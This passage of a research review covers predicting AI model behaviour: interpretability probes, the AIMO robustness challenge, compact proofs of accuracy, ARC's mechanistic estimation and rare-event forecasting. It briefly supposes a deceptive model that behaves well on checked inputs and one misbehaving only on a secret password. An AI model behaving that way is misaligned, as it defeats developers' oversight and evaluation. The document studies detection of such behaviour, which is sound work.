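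An anaesthetist could use a patient's red hair to predict how the patient will respond to an anaesthetic, but dyeing the hair would not change the response. Similarly, a hierarchical head may help a developer predict that a model follows the nesting rule without providing a way to make it do so. The correlation between having such a head and following the rule could also disappear in models trained differently, and a researcher who doesn't know why it exists would have trouble anticipating that.

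Neither experiment shows that one standard is right for every purpose. Li and colleagues' results count against the claim that only causal features can predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. But they come from small models with two known candidate rules, and anyone who thought of a string like `())(` could have run the models on it. The method would be most useful when nobody knows which inputs to try, which the experiment did not test. The researchers found the first-bracket rule from the models' outputs, not their attention.

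The results from Huang and colleagues support using causal analysis to choose among features that all predict well on familiar data. They do not show that a causal role is enough for good prediction, since some activations in early layers had strong causal effects but poorly predicted whether the model's answer was correct. This is probably because the model computes them equally well whether its final answer is right or wrong.

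Lee and colleagues give an example of a causal claim that needs predictions about unfamiliar inputs. In their example, every doctor in a translation model's training data is male and every male is a doctor, and a neuron causes the model to use masculine words in Spanish. The neuron could represent "doctor", which would make the model biased, or "male", which would not. Intervening on the neuron with familiar sentences cannot distinguish these interpretations, because both predict the same results, but using a sentence about a female doctor could. *Position* (2026), a paper that urges researchers to study how models change during training, recommends tests like this, in which the proposed mechanism should still work but competing shortcuts should fail.

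Lee and colleagues also rate four families of methods by whether their claims can be falsified, reproduced and used for prediction. In their ratings, no family meets all three standards, and attention patterns meet none of them. The bracket experiment is evidence against the rating for attention patterns, at least for small models.

### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

A competition held in 2026 tests prediction from internals on harder tasks. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposed it as a companion to the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for AI systems that solve olympiad problems. Entrants submit a program that is given a maths problem and a model that solves it. The program must predict whether the model would still succeed if the problem changed. The model's solution counts as robust if it would, and as spurious otherwise.

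The changes include rewording the problem, renaming its variables, moving it to a different setting, and adding typos or irrelevant information. Experts also make subtler edits. Some of these leave the problem with no solution, which the model should then report. The score is the percentage of correct predictions on hidden problems. One track includes large models, and another is limited to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

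Before the competition, the organisers tried two simple methods on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. A probe on the model's activations was right up to 58% of the time, and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty while reasoning was right up to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. According to the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* website, entries were due by 25 October 2026 and a workshop was scheduled for 11 December.

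Results from the validation stage are available for one team. Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, checked the published labels and found that they follow from

drop = largest value, over all types of change, of (accuracy on the original − accuracy after the change)

A model that always solves the original gets the label "robust" if the drop is at most 0.10 and "spurious" if it is at least 0.25. The organisers leave out cases in between.

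The team estimated each problem's difficulty from the model's activations. They trained linear probes on 497 other problems to predict how long a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, would reason before answering, then classified the easier problems as robust. Their program was right on 10 of 14 hidden validation cases in the small-model track and 14 of 21 in the main track. Always giving the best fixed answer for each model would have been right on 9 and 12, respectively. These small gains are weak evidence, especially since the team had used scores from the same hidden cases to choose their cut-offs. For 11 of the main-track cases, the program did not examine the model, because the team could not load gpt-oss-120b on the competition's hardware.

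The method was right on 28 of 34 published cases for small models, compared with 24 for predictions based only on the length of the problem and 18 for fixed answers. But the team had already used these cases to decide that easy problems should count as robust. A predictor that used only the words in the problem also ranked the cases almost as well as the probes did (AUROC 0.871 versus 0.883).

Text worked so well partly because the labels seem to depend more on the problem than on the model. When two of the small models had labels for the same published problem, the labels agreed in all 20 pairs. At least in this sample, a program could do well without distinguishing one model's reasoning from another's. The most common reason for a "spurious" label seems to have been a failure to detect that a problem had become unsolvable, although this is based on only seven problems. In a separate test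 with contradictory problems, one of the models, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, did not point out the contradiction in any of 274 attempts.

The difficulty probe, like some of the heads in the bracket models, could predict without identifying a cause. When Ishraq and colleagues shifted Qwen3.5-4B's activations along the probe's direction, the probe's later readings changed but the model reasoned for just as long. They tried only one layer and one strength, so a larger change might have had an effect.

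The method also failed on a different set of problems. On 137 cases from MATH, a collection of mostly easier competition problems, its AUROC fell to 0.346, meaning that harder problems tended to be more robust. Most of the labels there were determined by one type of change, moving a problem to a different setting, which was applied more often to the easy problems. The link between difficulty and robustness therefore depended on which changes the models faced.

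## Calculating average performance from the weights

The predictors in the previous section mostly learned from examples of how models behave, and some of them failed when the examples changed. Researchers can also try to calculate a model's average performance directly from its weights and the distribution of inputs, which together determine it completely. They can then test an explanation of the model by checking whether it makes the calculation more accurate or lets them do it with less computation.

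### Proving that a small model is accurate

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned explanations of small transformers into mathematical proofs of the models' accuracy. The models read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. They trained 151 of these models from different random seeds, and on average the models gave the right answer for 99.92% of all possible inputs.

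The researchers first worked out how the models find the largest of four numbers. The attention head divides its attention among the numbers, and each number gets about 3.4 times as much as a number that is smaller by 1. The head then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their attention, so the largest number normally gets the highest score. Given 50, 49, 12 and 3, the head gives about 77% of its attention to 50 and nearly all the rest to 49. Inputs such as 50, 49, 49 and 49 are harder, because 50 gets only 53%. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but all four random numbers are that small only about 0.01% of the time. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the researchers removed its effect on attention, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

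They then used this mechanism to prove statements of the form

accuracy ≥ b

about individual trained models. Each proof has a procedure that calculates b from the weights, and a general argument that the result can never exceed the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The general argument is short, so the length of a proof is roughly the number of operations in the calculation.

The longest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, nearly 17 million, and counts the correct answers. It requires no understanding of the model and gives the exact accuracy, but it takes about 140 trillion (2⁴⁷) operations. Nobody could do this for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens.

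A shorter proof uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average. Gross and colleagues show that the model must get the input 50, 12, 30, 7 right if it gets a set of simpler inputs right, such as 50, 12, 12, 7 and 50, 30, 30, 7. The simpler inputs have the same largest and last numbers, and at most one other number. A mixture of 12 and 30 cannot push the output further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two does alone. The proof therefore has to check only combinations of three numbers, whose count grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

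This cubic proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, 4 million times fewer than checking every input, and it guarantees an average accuracy of 95.31%. The models' actual accuracy is 4.6 percentage points higher. The difference comes from inputs that the models get right but the proof cannot certify, either because a simpler input fails or because the proof assumes the least favourable order of the numbers.

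To shorten the proof further, the researchers had to avoid checking every combination of three numbers and rely more on the mechanism. Because attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, a proof can group all the numbers well below the largest and check only the group's worst case. The table compares the results.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
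| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with worst cases taken separately | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The last row shows how much weaker a proof's guarantee can become when it takes the worst case of each part separately. Suppose one part of a model adds y to the score of the right answer and another part subtracts y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. The two parts always cancel out. But the worst case for the first part is 0 and the worst case for the second is −10, so a proof that considers them separately has to allow for a total of −10. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem, and doubled the guaranteed accuracy, by moving the predictable part of one contribution into the other before taking the worst cases.

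The ablations described earlier replace the unexplained parts of a model with zeros or averages. A proof in effect replaces them with whatever would harm the model most, so it is a much stricter test of an explanation. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be better for models whose attention came closer to depending on size alone. But this trend accounted for only 41% of the variation, even for the type of proof where it was clearest.

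### How small errors add up

The explanation of these models was incomplete even though they have only one layer. Gross and colleagues did not understand how the weights produce copying, so they could not shorten that part of the proof. They could only multiply out the matrices and look at the result.

The researchers had a different problem with attention. The model calculates its attention scores by multiplying four matrices, and the result contains one pattern, the preference for larger numbers, that is about 600 times as strong as the next. If the researchers multiply the matrices first and then keep only this pattern, the error is small. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying would take less computation, but then they have to assume that the four errors combine in the worst possible way. This gives a limit on the total error that is orders of magnitude too high, so the resulting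 proof guarantees almost nothing.

Suppose, for example, that a score contains 100 errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. At worst they add up to 1, but if their signs are independent, the total is typically about √100 × 0.01 = 0.1. The gap between the worst case and the typical error can widen quickly in a deep network, because each layer processes the errors of the layer before. If each layer could at worst double the error it receives, the worst-case limit would grow about a thousandfold over ten layers, even if the actual error never grew.

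Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up in a particular network, so a short proof could not rule out such a build-up. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates that assume unexplained errors behave typically. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, has since concentrated on such estimates.

### The matching sampling principle

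Any such estimate has to compete with sampling, which works on every model and needs no explanation at all. Running a model on N random inputs estimates its average output with an expected squared error of

variance of the output / N

The Alignment Research Center conjectures in *Competing with sampling* (2025) that, given a suitable explanation of a network's structure, deducing its average performance from the weights can always work at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computation. It calls this the matching sampling principle.

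To state it in symbols, let M(c, x) be the output of a network with weights θ, where x is a random input and c is a context, such as the general situation the network is in. An estimator G receives the weights, an explanation π that is not much longer than the weights, the context, and a tolerance ε. It can take about as long as running the network on 1/ε² inputs, and it must satisfy

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))]

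The left side is the estimator's squared error, averaged over contexts. The right side is the error that sampling would have with 1/ε² inputs. With ε = 0.01, for example, the estimator has to match the accuracy of 10,000 samples in roughly the time it takes to draw them. The formula includes a context because, if there were only one average to estimate, the explanation could simply include it.

The principle also requires the estimator to be mechanistic, a term that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not managed to define formally. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one of its researchers offers the rule of thumb that a mechanistic estimator should never assume that behaviour it hasn't seen is like the behaviour it has. Suppose a network reads 20 bits, and a crude explanation suggests that its average output is 0. It then outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would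 put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would change its answer only for those 100 inputs, giving an average of 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001.

That answer is terrible if the network always outputs 1. ARC replies that there must then be a short explanation of why it does, and that the estimator needs this explanation. The rule is so strict because training optimises a model to look good to its developers. A deceptive model could behave well on every input that anyone checks and badly on others, and sampling would then give a reassuring answer.

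### Three one-in-a-million conditions

ARC uses a simple example to show how structure can help. Suppose that a program checks a model's outputs and reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, and each condition holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Observing one catastrophe by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate their probabilities separately with roughly 3 million runs, or fewer if they also understand what causes each.

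This works only if the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the probability of a catastrophe would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher, but the three separate estimates would be the same. So even a perfect account of each condition is not enough to calculate the overall risk unless the explanation also includes how the conditions are related.

This example is easy to follow, but ARC doesn't expect people to follow explanations of real networks, which it thinks could be as large and incomprehensible as the networks themselves. A program would take the explanation as input and calculate an estimate, so nobody would have to read it. *AlgZoo* (Alignment Research Center, 2026) treats explaining a model trained for some task as nearly the same thing as mechanistically estimating how well it does the task.

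An explanation like this would be useless to a participant in a simulatability experiment. The company with the chatbot from the beginning could still use it to estimate how many phishing emails to expect per million requests, but would not learn, in terms it could understand, why the chatbot writes them.

Someone also has to find the explanation. ARC proposes building it up during training, by recording each new piece of structure as the network acquires it, and hopes this would take no more computation than the training itself. Analysing only the finished network might not be enough. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs, and a network's weights could in principle be just as uninformative.

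### Passing a distribution through a network

ARC's clearest success so far is with networks that have random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple function to every entry of the result. They mostly used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The inputs were random numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve).

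Their method, cumulant propagation, takes a summary of the whole distribution of inputs and works out how each layer changes it, without running the network on any input. The summary is a list of numbers called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third order and above are all zero for a bell curve, and they measure how far a distribution departs from one, for example by being lopsided.

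The calculation starts with inputs with an average of 0, a variance of 1 and no other non-zero cumulants. Multiplying by a matrix of weights is easy, because exact rules give the cumulants of a weighted sum. For instance, if z = 3x₁ + 4x₂, the variance of z is 3² + 4² = 25. Applying ReLU is harder. If z follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, the average of ReLU(z) is 5/√(2π) ≈ 1.99, but ReLU(z) no longer follows a bell curve, so the method has to approximate from the second layer on.

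A network with one neuron per layer shows how the approximation works. Suppose the first layer calculates a = ReLU(x), and the output is ReLU(a − 0.5). Half the time a is zero, so its distribution is lopsided, with an average of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. Treating this distribution as a bell curve with the same average and variance gives an estimated average output of 0.186, while the true average is 0.198. Including the third-order cumulant, which measures the lopsidedness, raises the estimate to 0.197.

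Wide networks are easier because each neuron adds up many values from the layer before, and with random weights these sums approximately follow a bell curve. The covariance between two different neurons gets smaller as the network gets wider, but the variance of a single neuron does not. Wu and colleagues therefore use a more accurate method to calculate cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once, and for some versions they also track one extra total. When they left out both refinements, the error stopped shrinking as the network got wider.

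### How the method compares with sampling

If each layer has n neurons and the method tracks cumulants up to order K, the expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ. Higher orders are more accurate but take much more computation. Wu and colleagues prove that, to reach an expected squared error of about ε², the computation grows as

sampling: n²/ε²

cumulant propagation: n/ε²

so their best method is faster by a factor of n, the width of the network. This ignores constant factors, which may be large. The proof also assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial functions in place of ReLU, and a target error small enough to require cumulants of at least second order.

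Experiments with ReLU networks gave similar results. On networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, the best versions of the method beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they reached the same accuracy with less than 1/100 of the computation, according to Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026). These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling because the researchers have not tried to optimise their code for the hardware.

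The advantage shrinks quickly as networks get deeper. At the same width, the best versions were about 1,000 times better than sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times better with four. With eight, they were worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. The theory implies that they would outperform sampling again in a wide enough network, but Wu and colleagues do not know whether any such method can do at least as well as sampling as the number of layers grows without limit.

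### Estimating rare events

The results for rare events matter most for safety. For an event with a small probability p, an estimate from N samples has a typical relative error of about

1/√(pN)

When an event's probability p is 1/N, where N is the sample size, the relative error of the estimate is 100%, no better than guessing that the event never happens. When p is 100 times smaller, the relative error is 1,000%, because most samples contain no examples of the event and the estimate is far too high when a sample does contain one.

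To test their method on rare events, Wu and colleagues changed the last step of a network to output 1 if a value was above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output was the probability of exceeding 3. The method tracked cumulants up to third order and took about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Its relative error was under 30% for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, which is 100 times rarer than 1 in 5,695. It outperformed sampling and three other methods until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than 1 in 5,695.

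Unlike methods that extrapolate from sampled outputs, this method works without anyone observing the event or anything close to it. ARC had earlier studied rare outputs of transformers with one to four layers. *Low probability estimation*, a 2025 talk, reports that methods using the models' internals outperformed plain sampling for those models too.

ARC hopes eventually to train models against such estimates. If a disastrous event is so rare that it never occurs during ordinary training, the model learns nothing about avoiding it. An estimate calculated from the weights could still include the event, and developers could adjust the weights to make it less likely. As a first step, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another network with random weights. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

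### Attempts with deeper networks

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) started a public contest to find better methods. ARC acknowledges in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that its own methods fail as networks get deeper. Contestants estimate the average outputs of random networks with a limited amount of computation, and they can use sampling. The first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. The second phase used 16 layers of 1,024 neurons and closed on 17 October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

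At a depth of 32, sampling was more accurate than cumulant propagation. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's unofficial summary, describes an improved form of cumulant propagation that had 48% less squared error than the fourth-order version by Wu and colleagues and used about 1/200 of the compute. Its error was still 7.94 times that of a sampling method that spreads its inputs out evenly instead of choosing them at random.

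Knowledge of the weights still helped when contestants combined it with sampling. The same team calculated averages for the ninth layer from the weights, compared them with the sampled averages, and used the difference to correct the final estimate. This reduced the squared error by 17.6% and improved the results for 34 of 50 networks. A second-phase entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), reports that an average of the two kinds of estimate, with the calculated one counting for 75%, was more accurate than either alone.

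### Trained networks

None of these results apply directly to trained networks. Cumulant propagation leaves out high-order cumulants because it assumes they are small, which is reasonable for random weights. But training can make a few of them important, and someone would have to specify which ones to track.

ARC has tried to calculate the accuracy of some very small trained networks, which read a sequence of numbers and report the position of the second largest. The Alignment Research Center gave these results in January 2026:

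| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Estimate calculated from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Much cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | About as good as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No method yet matches sampling |

For the smallest network, the researchers showed that the possible inputs divide into six regions, and that in each region the network compares a₀x₀ with a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the two numbers. The network is always right in four of the regions. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ should be equal but differ by about one part in 2¹¹, so the network makes mistakes when the two numbers are almost the same. These mistakes cover a thin wedge of the possible inputs, a fraction of about

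1/(2π × 2¹¹) ≈ 1/13,000

which is very close to the error rate measured by running the network. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of inputs to be as accurate.

Checking regions one by one soon becomes impossible, because their number can grow exponentially with the length of the calculation. For the network with 32 parameters, the researchers reduced the work by finding parts that were approximately symmetrical.

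The network with 432 parameters is the most informative case for whether understanding a network's features is enough to know its overall behaviour. It has 16 neurons, and ARC worked out approximately what five of them do. One, for example, holds the largest number so far, excluding the most recent one, and others use the largest number with a different recent one excluded. The researchers also used this idea to build by hand a larger network that does the task with 99% accuracy.

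But they could not use this understanding to estimate the trained network's accuracy in a way that competes with sampling. Most of the other 11 neurons have too many connections to analyse in the same way. The descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, and the errors matter more for the more complex neurons, much as in the proofs by Gross and colleagues. ARC said that matching sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough.

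ARC has also made some progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the weights after that layer are trained. ARC does not expect cumulant propagation to work on these networks, because training could make any of the cumulants large. Its alternative method requires summing an infinite series, and in 2025 ARC could do this efficiently enough only when the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input.

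Real inputs are a further problem. The networks in these studies receive random numbers from a known distribution, but nobody has a formula for the requests that people send to a chatbot. Nobody could work out from the weights how many users will ask for help with homework. The Alignment Research Center suggests estimating the input distribution from data and using mechanistic methods only for the model. It considers this safe because users' requests, unlike the model's weights, have not been optimised to look good to developers. It says it has spent very little time on this problem.

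The same account says that ARC does not fully understand, in even one non-trivial case, how to identify the structure a network has learned and use it in an estimate. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, says that methods for trained networks are the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who came back to lead ARC that year, points out that anyone can measure how often the language model GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of maths problem, but nobody can calculate the rate by analysing how the model works. He thinks an explanation very likely exists, but sees a less than 50% chance that finding such explanations is practical. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

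## Predicting performance from behaviour alone

Researchers can often forecast a language model's success rate from its past outputs or those of smaller models, without knowing how the model works. If an explanation of the model's internals predicts its behaviour no better than these forecasts, the prediction is not evidence that the explanation is useful.

### Why averages are easier to predict than single outputs

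Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, independently of the others. It will nearly always get between 672 and 728 right, so anyone can predict its score to within about three percentage points. But on any single question, the best prediction is "correct", which is wrong 30% of the time.

Averages can also follow a steady trend even when individual items do not. The table shows invented success rates on three problems for models of three sizes.

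| Problem | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| B | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| C | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Average | 20% | 40% | 60% |

A straight line through the first two averages predicts the third exactly. The same method predicts 0% for problem B and 90% for problem C, both wrong by 60 points. The average comes out right because the two errors cancel. If the large model's training had made it worse at all three problems, the errors would not have cancelled.

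An average can follow a different type of curve from every item in it. If a model has k attempts at a problem and succeeds with probability p each time, the chance that every attempt fails is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found that the failure rate on each maths problem fell exponentially, but the average success rate improved much more slowly, following a power law, because some problems have tiny success rates. If the model has a 50% chance of solving one problem and a 1% chance of solving another, it will almost always solve the first within ten attempts but has a 90% chance of failing the second, so nearly all further improvement comes from the second. The shape of the average curve therefore depends on the mix of problems and is little evidence of how the model solves any of them.

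### Scaling laws for benchmark scores

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it. In a well-known early case, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's success rate on part of HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, using the formula

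−E[log(pass rate)] = α / Cᵏ

where C is the training compute, the average is over problems, and α and k are constants fitted to the smaller models. The forecast was accurate, although the report notes that performance on an individual problem sometimes gets worse as models grow.

Later work found that many benchmarks are less predictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance improved smoothly on only 18 of them (39%) as models got better at predicting text. On the others it was noisy, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, changed direction or got worse. The pattern also depended on details of the experiment. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which differed, for example, in the number of answer choices.

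Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, got better results by predicting accuracy directly from compute:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Here Q is accuracy, rescaled for multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero. If Q is 50% and α is 0.3, ten times as much compute roughly halves −ln Q, from 0.69 to 0.35, which raises Q to 71%. Another tenfold increase raises it to 84%. The Apple researchers fitted the formula to smaller models and tested it on models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across 12 benchmarks, the error averaged 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on school maths problems.

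The two studies are compatible because they tested different conditions. For this test, Krajewski and colleagues kept the training data and the ratio of data to model size fixed, and fitted the formula only to models that scored at least five points above guessing. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on different data, and included tasks on which small models do no better than guessing. A scaling law is therefore most reliable when the new model is a larger version of the earlier models and those models can already do some of the task. The forecasts by Krajewski and colleagues also covered a much smaller increase in compute than OpenAI's had.

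In January 2026, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaced the fixed formula with a neural network trained on the progress of many publicly available models. The network predicted performance on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard scaling law. It also worked on families of models it had not been trained on.

### Rating questions and models on the same scales

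Even a perfect forecast of a model's score doesn't show which questions it will get right. If a forecaster knows only that a model scores 80% on a test, they will give every question the same 80% chance of a correct answer. The AUROC of those predictions is 0.5, the same as for guessing.

To do better, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) rated questions by what they require. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* presents their rubrics for 18 demands, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences and how unusual the question is. GPT-4o used each rubric to rate each question from 0 to 5, with 5 including anything harder. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10ˡ⁻¹ can meet a demand at level l, so about one in 1,000 can meet a demand at level 4. Each question also has a nineteenth number, the chance that a guess is wrong, which is 75% when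 there are four options.

Five of the researchers checked a sample of the ratings, with three people rating each item and discussing any large disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 usually counts as good. GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

The researchers rated 15 language models on the same scales. To measure a model's ability on one scale, they took the questions on which no other demand was higher, plotted the model's success rate at each level and fitted an S-shaped curve. The ability is roughly the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B's ability was 4.3 for knowledge of natural sciences, and it got 62% of the relevant questions right. Adding enough copies of the level 5 questions would lower that percentage to below 40, but the ability would still be 4.3.

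These ratings can explain some failures without examining a model's internals. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, a set of olympiad problems, although both supposedly test mathematical reasoning. The model's quantitative reasoning ability was rated 4.5, which is well above the level 2 that a typical GSM8K problem requires but close to the level 4 or 5 that OlymMATH Hard often requires.

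To predict single answers, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose predictions are averaged) for each model. Each forest used a question's 19 ratings to estimate the probability that the model would answer correctly. They compared these forests with a random forest that used a numerical summary of the question's words, and with a small Llama model fine-tuned to predict success from the full text. The table gives the average AUROC from their 2025 preprint with the same title, weighted towards more accurate models.

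| Information used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 19 ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Full text (fine-tuned Llama) | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Summary of the words | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

Predictions from the ratings were no better than predictions from the full text on familiar tasks, but they were better on unfamiliar ones. Once GPT-4o had produced the ratings, training took about four seconds per model on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned Llama.

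The researchers also measured calibration error by grouping questions with similar predicted probabilities and comparing each group's average prediction with its actual success rate. The average gap was 1.1 percentage points on familiar tasks and 3.7 on new benchmarks, where the fine-tuned Llama's was 12.1. A model's predicted overall score can't be off by more than this gap, so here averaging the predictions for single questions gives a good estimate of overall performance.

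The predictions got worse mainly for models that reason at length before answering. For OpenAI's o1, AUROC fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.882 to 0.826. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues partly attribute this to a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge the best models. They also removed about 12% of the questions because two grading models did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o's answers were right. Performance on the messier questions people ask in practice might be harder to predict.

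### A benchmark for predictors

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) is a common test for methods that predict whether a language model will answer a given question correctly. It scores each predictor and language model as a pair. Scoring the predictor alone would give high marks to useless pairs, since a model that always fails is perfectly predictable.

The main measure is the share of questions that a user can give to the model while keeping its error rate on them within a chosen limit. The user accepts only questions whose predicted chance of success is above a threshold, and sets that threshold as low as the limit allows. Suppose the limit is 10% and there are 100 questions. If the model correctly answers 45 of the 50 questions with the highest predicted chance of success, and accepting any more would push the error rate above 10%, the score is 50%.

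Pacchiardi and colleagues tested 12 simple predictors, all based on the question's text, on each of 41 models. They trained the predictors on part of MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult multiple-choice questions. On other MMLU-Pro questions, most predictors were close to chance, and the best had an AUROC of about 0.7. The share of questions a user could accept dropped sharply when the error limit fell from 20% to 10%, and was near zero for limits below 5%. Results were worse on a separate set of reasoning tasks.

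These scores are much lower than those of the similar text-based predictors in the table above. One likely reason is that Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues mixed 20 benchmarks of very different difficulty, so a predictor could do well by identifying the kind of question. On a single benchmark, it has to distinguish between much more similar questions.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

None of these methods is designed for failures so rare that they never appear in testing. Jones and colleagues forecast such failures from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour. They use the highest probabilities in a small test to estimate how high the probabilities might go among many more queries.

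They convert each elicitation probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, implies that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If one query in n has a score of at least ψ(n), then for large n

ψ(n) ≈ a + b ln n

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, extend the line to a larger n, and convert the result back into a probability.

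Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. On a straight line, it shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in queries:

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability expected | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
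| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |

A developer who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly see no failures at all.

Jones and colleagues tested this on queries that asked Claude models how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments they used the probability of one specific harmful answer, because they could calculate it without drawing samples. They compared their forecasts with those of a log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

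| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency (from 1,000 queries) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of 50, but a few very bad forecasts probably account for much of it. Of the forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk for 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal model. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

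In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of harmful information. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, but their average absolute error was still 17 percentage points.

This method predicts aggregate behaviour from single inputs without any account of a mechanism. It assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones, which fails if attackers adapt or people start using the model differently. Jones and colleagues also checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, far short of the billions of queries a popular model receives. Finally, the method works only if the riskiest test queries give some indication of worse ones. If a model misbehaved only when a request contained a secret password, the elicitation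 probabilities of ordinary requests would not reveal this.

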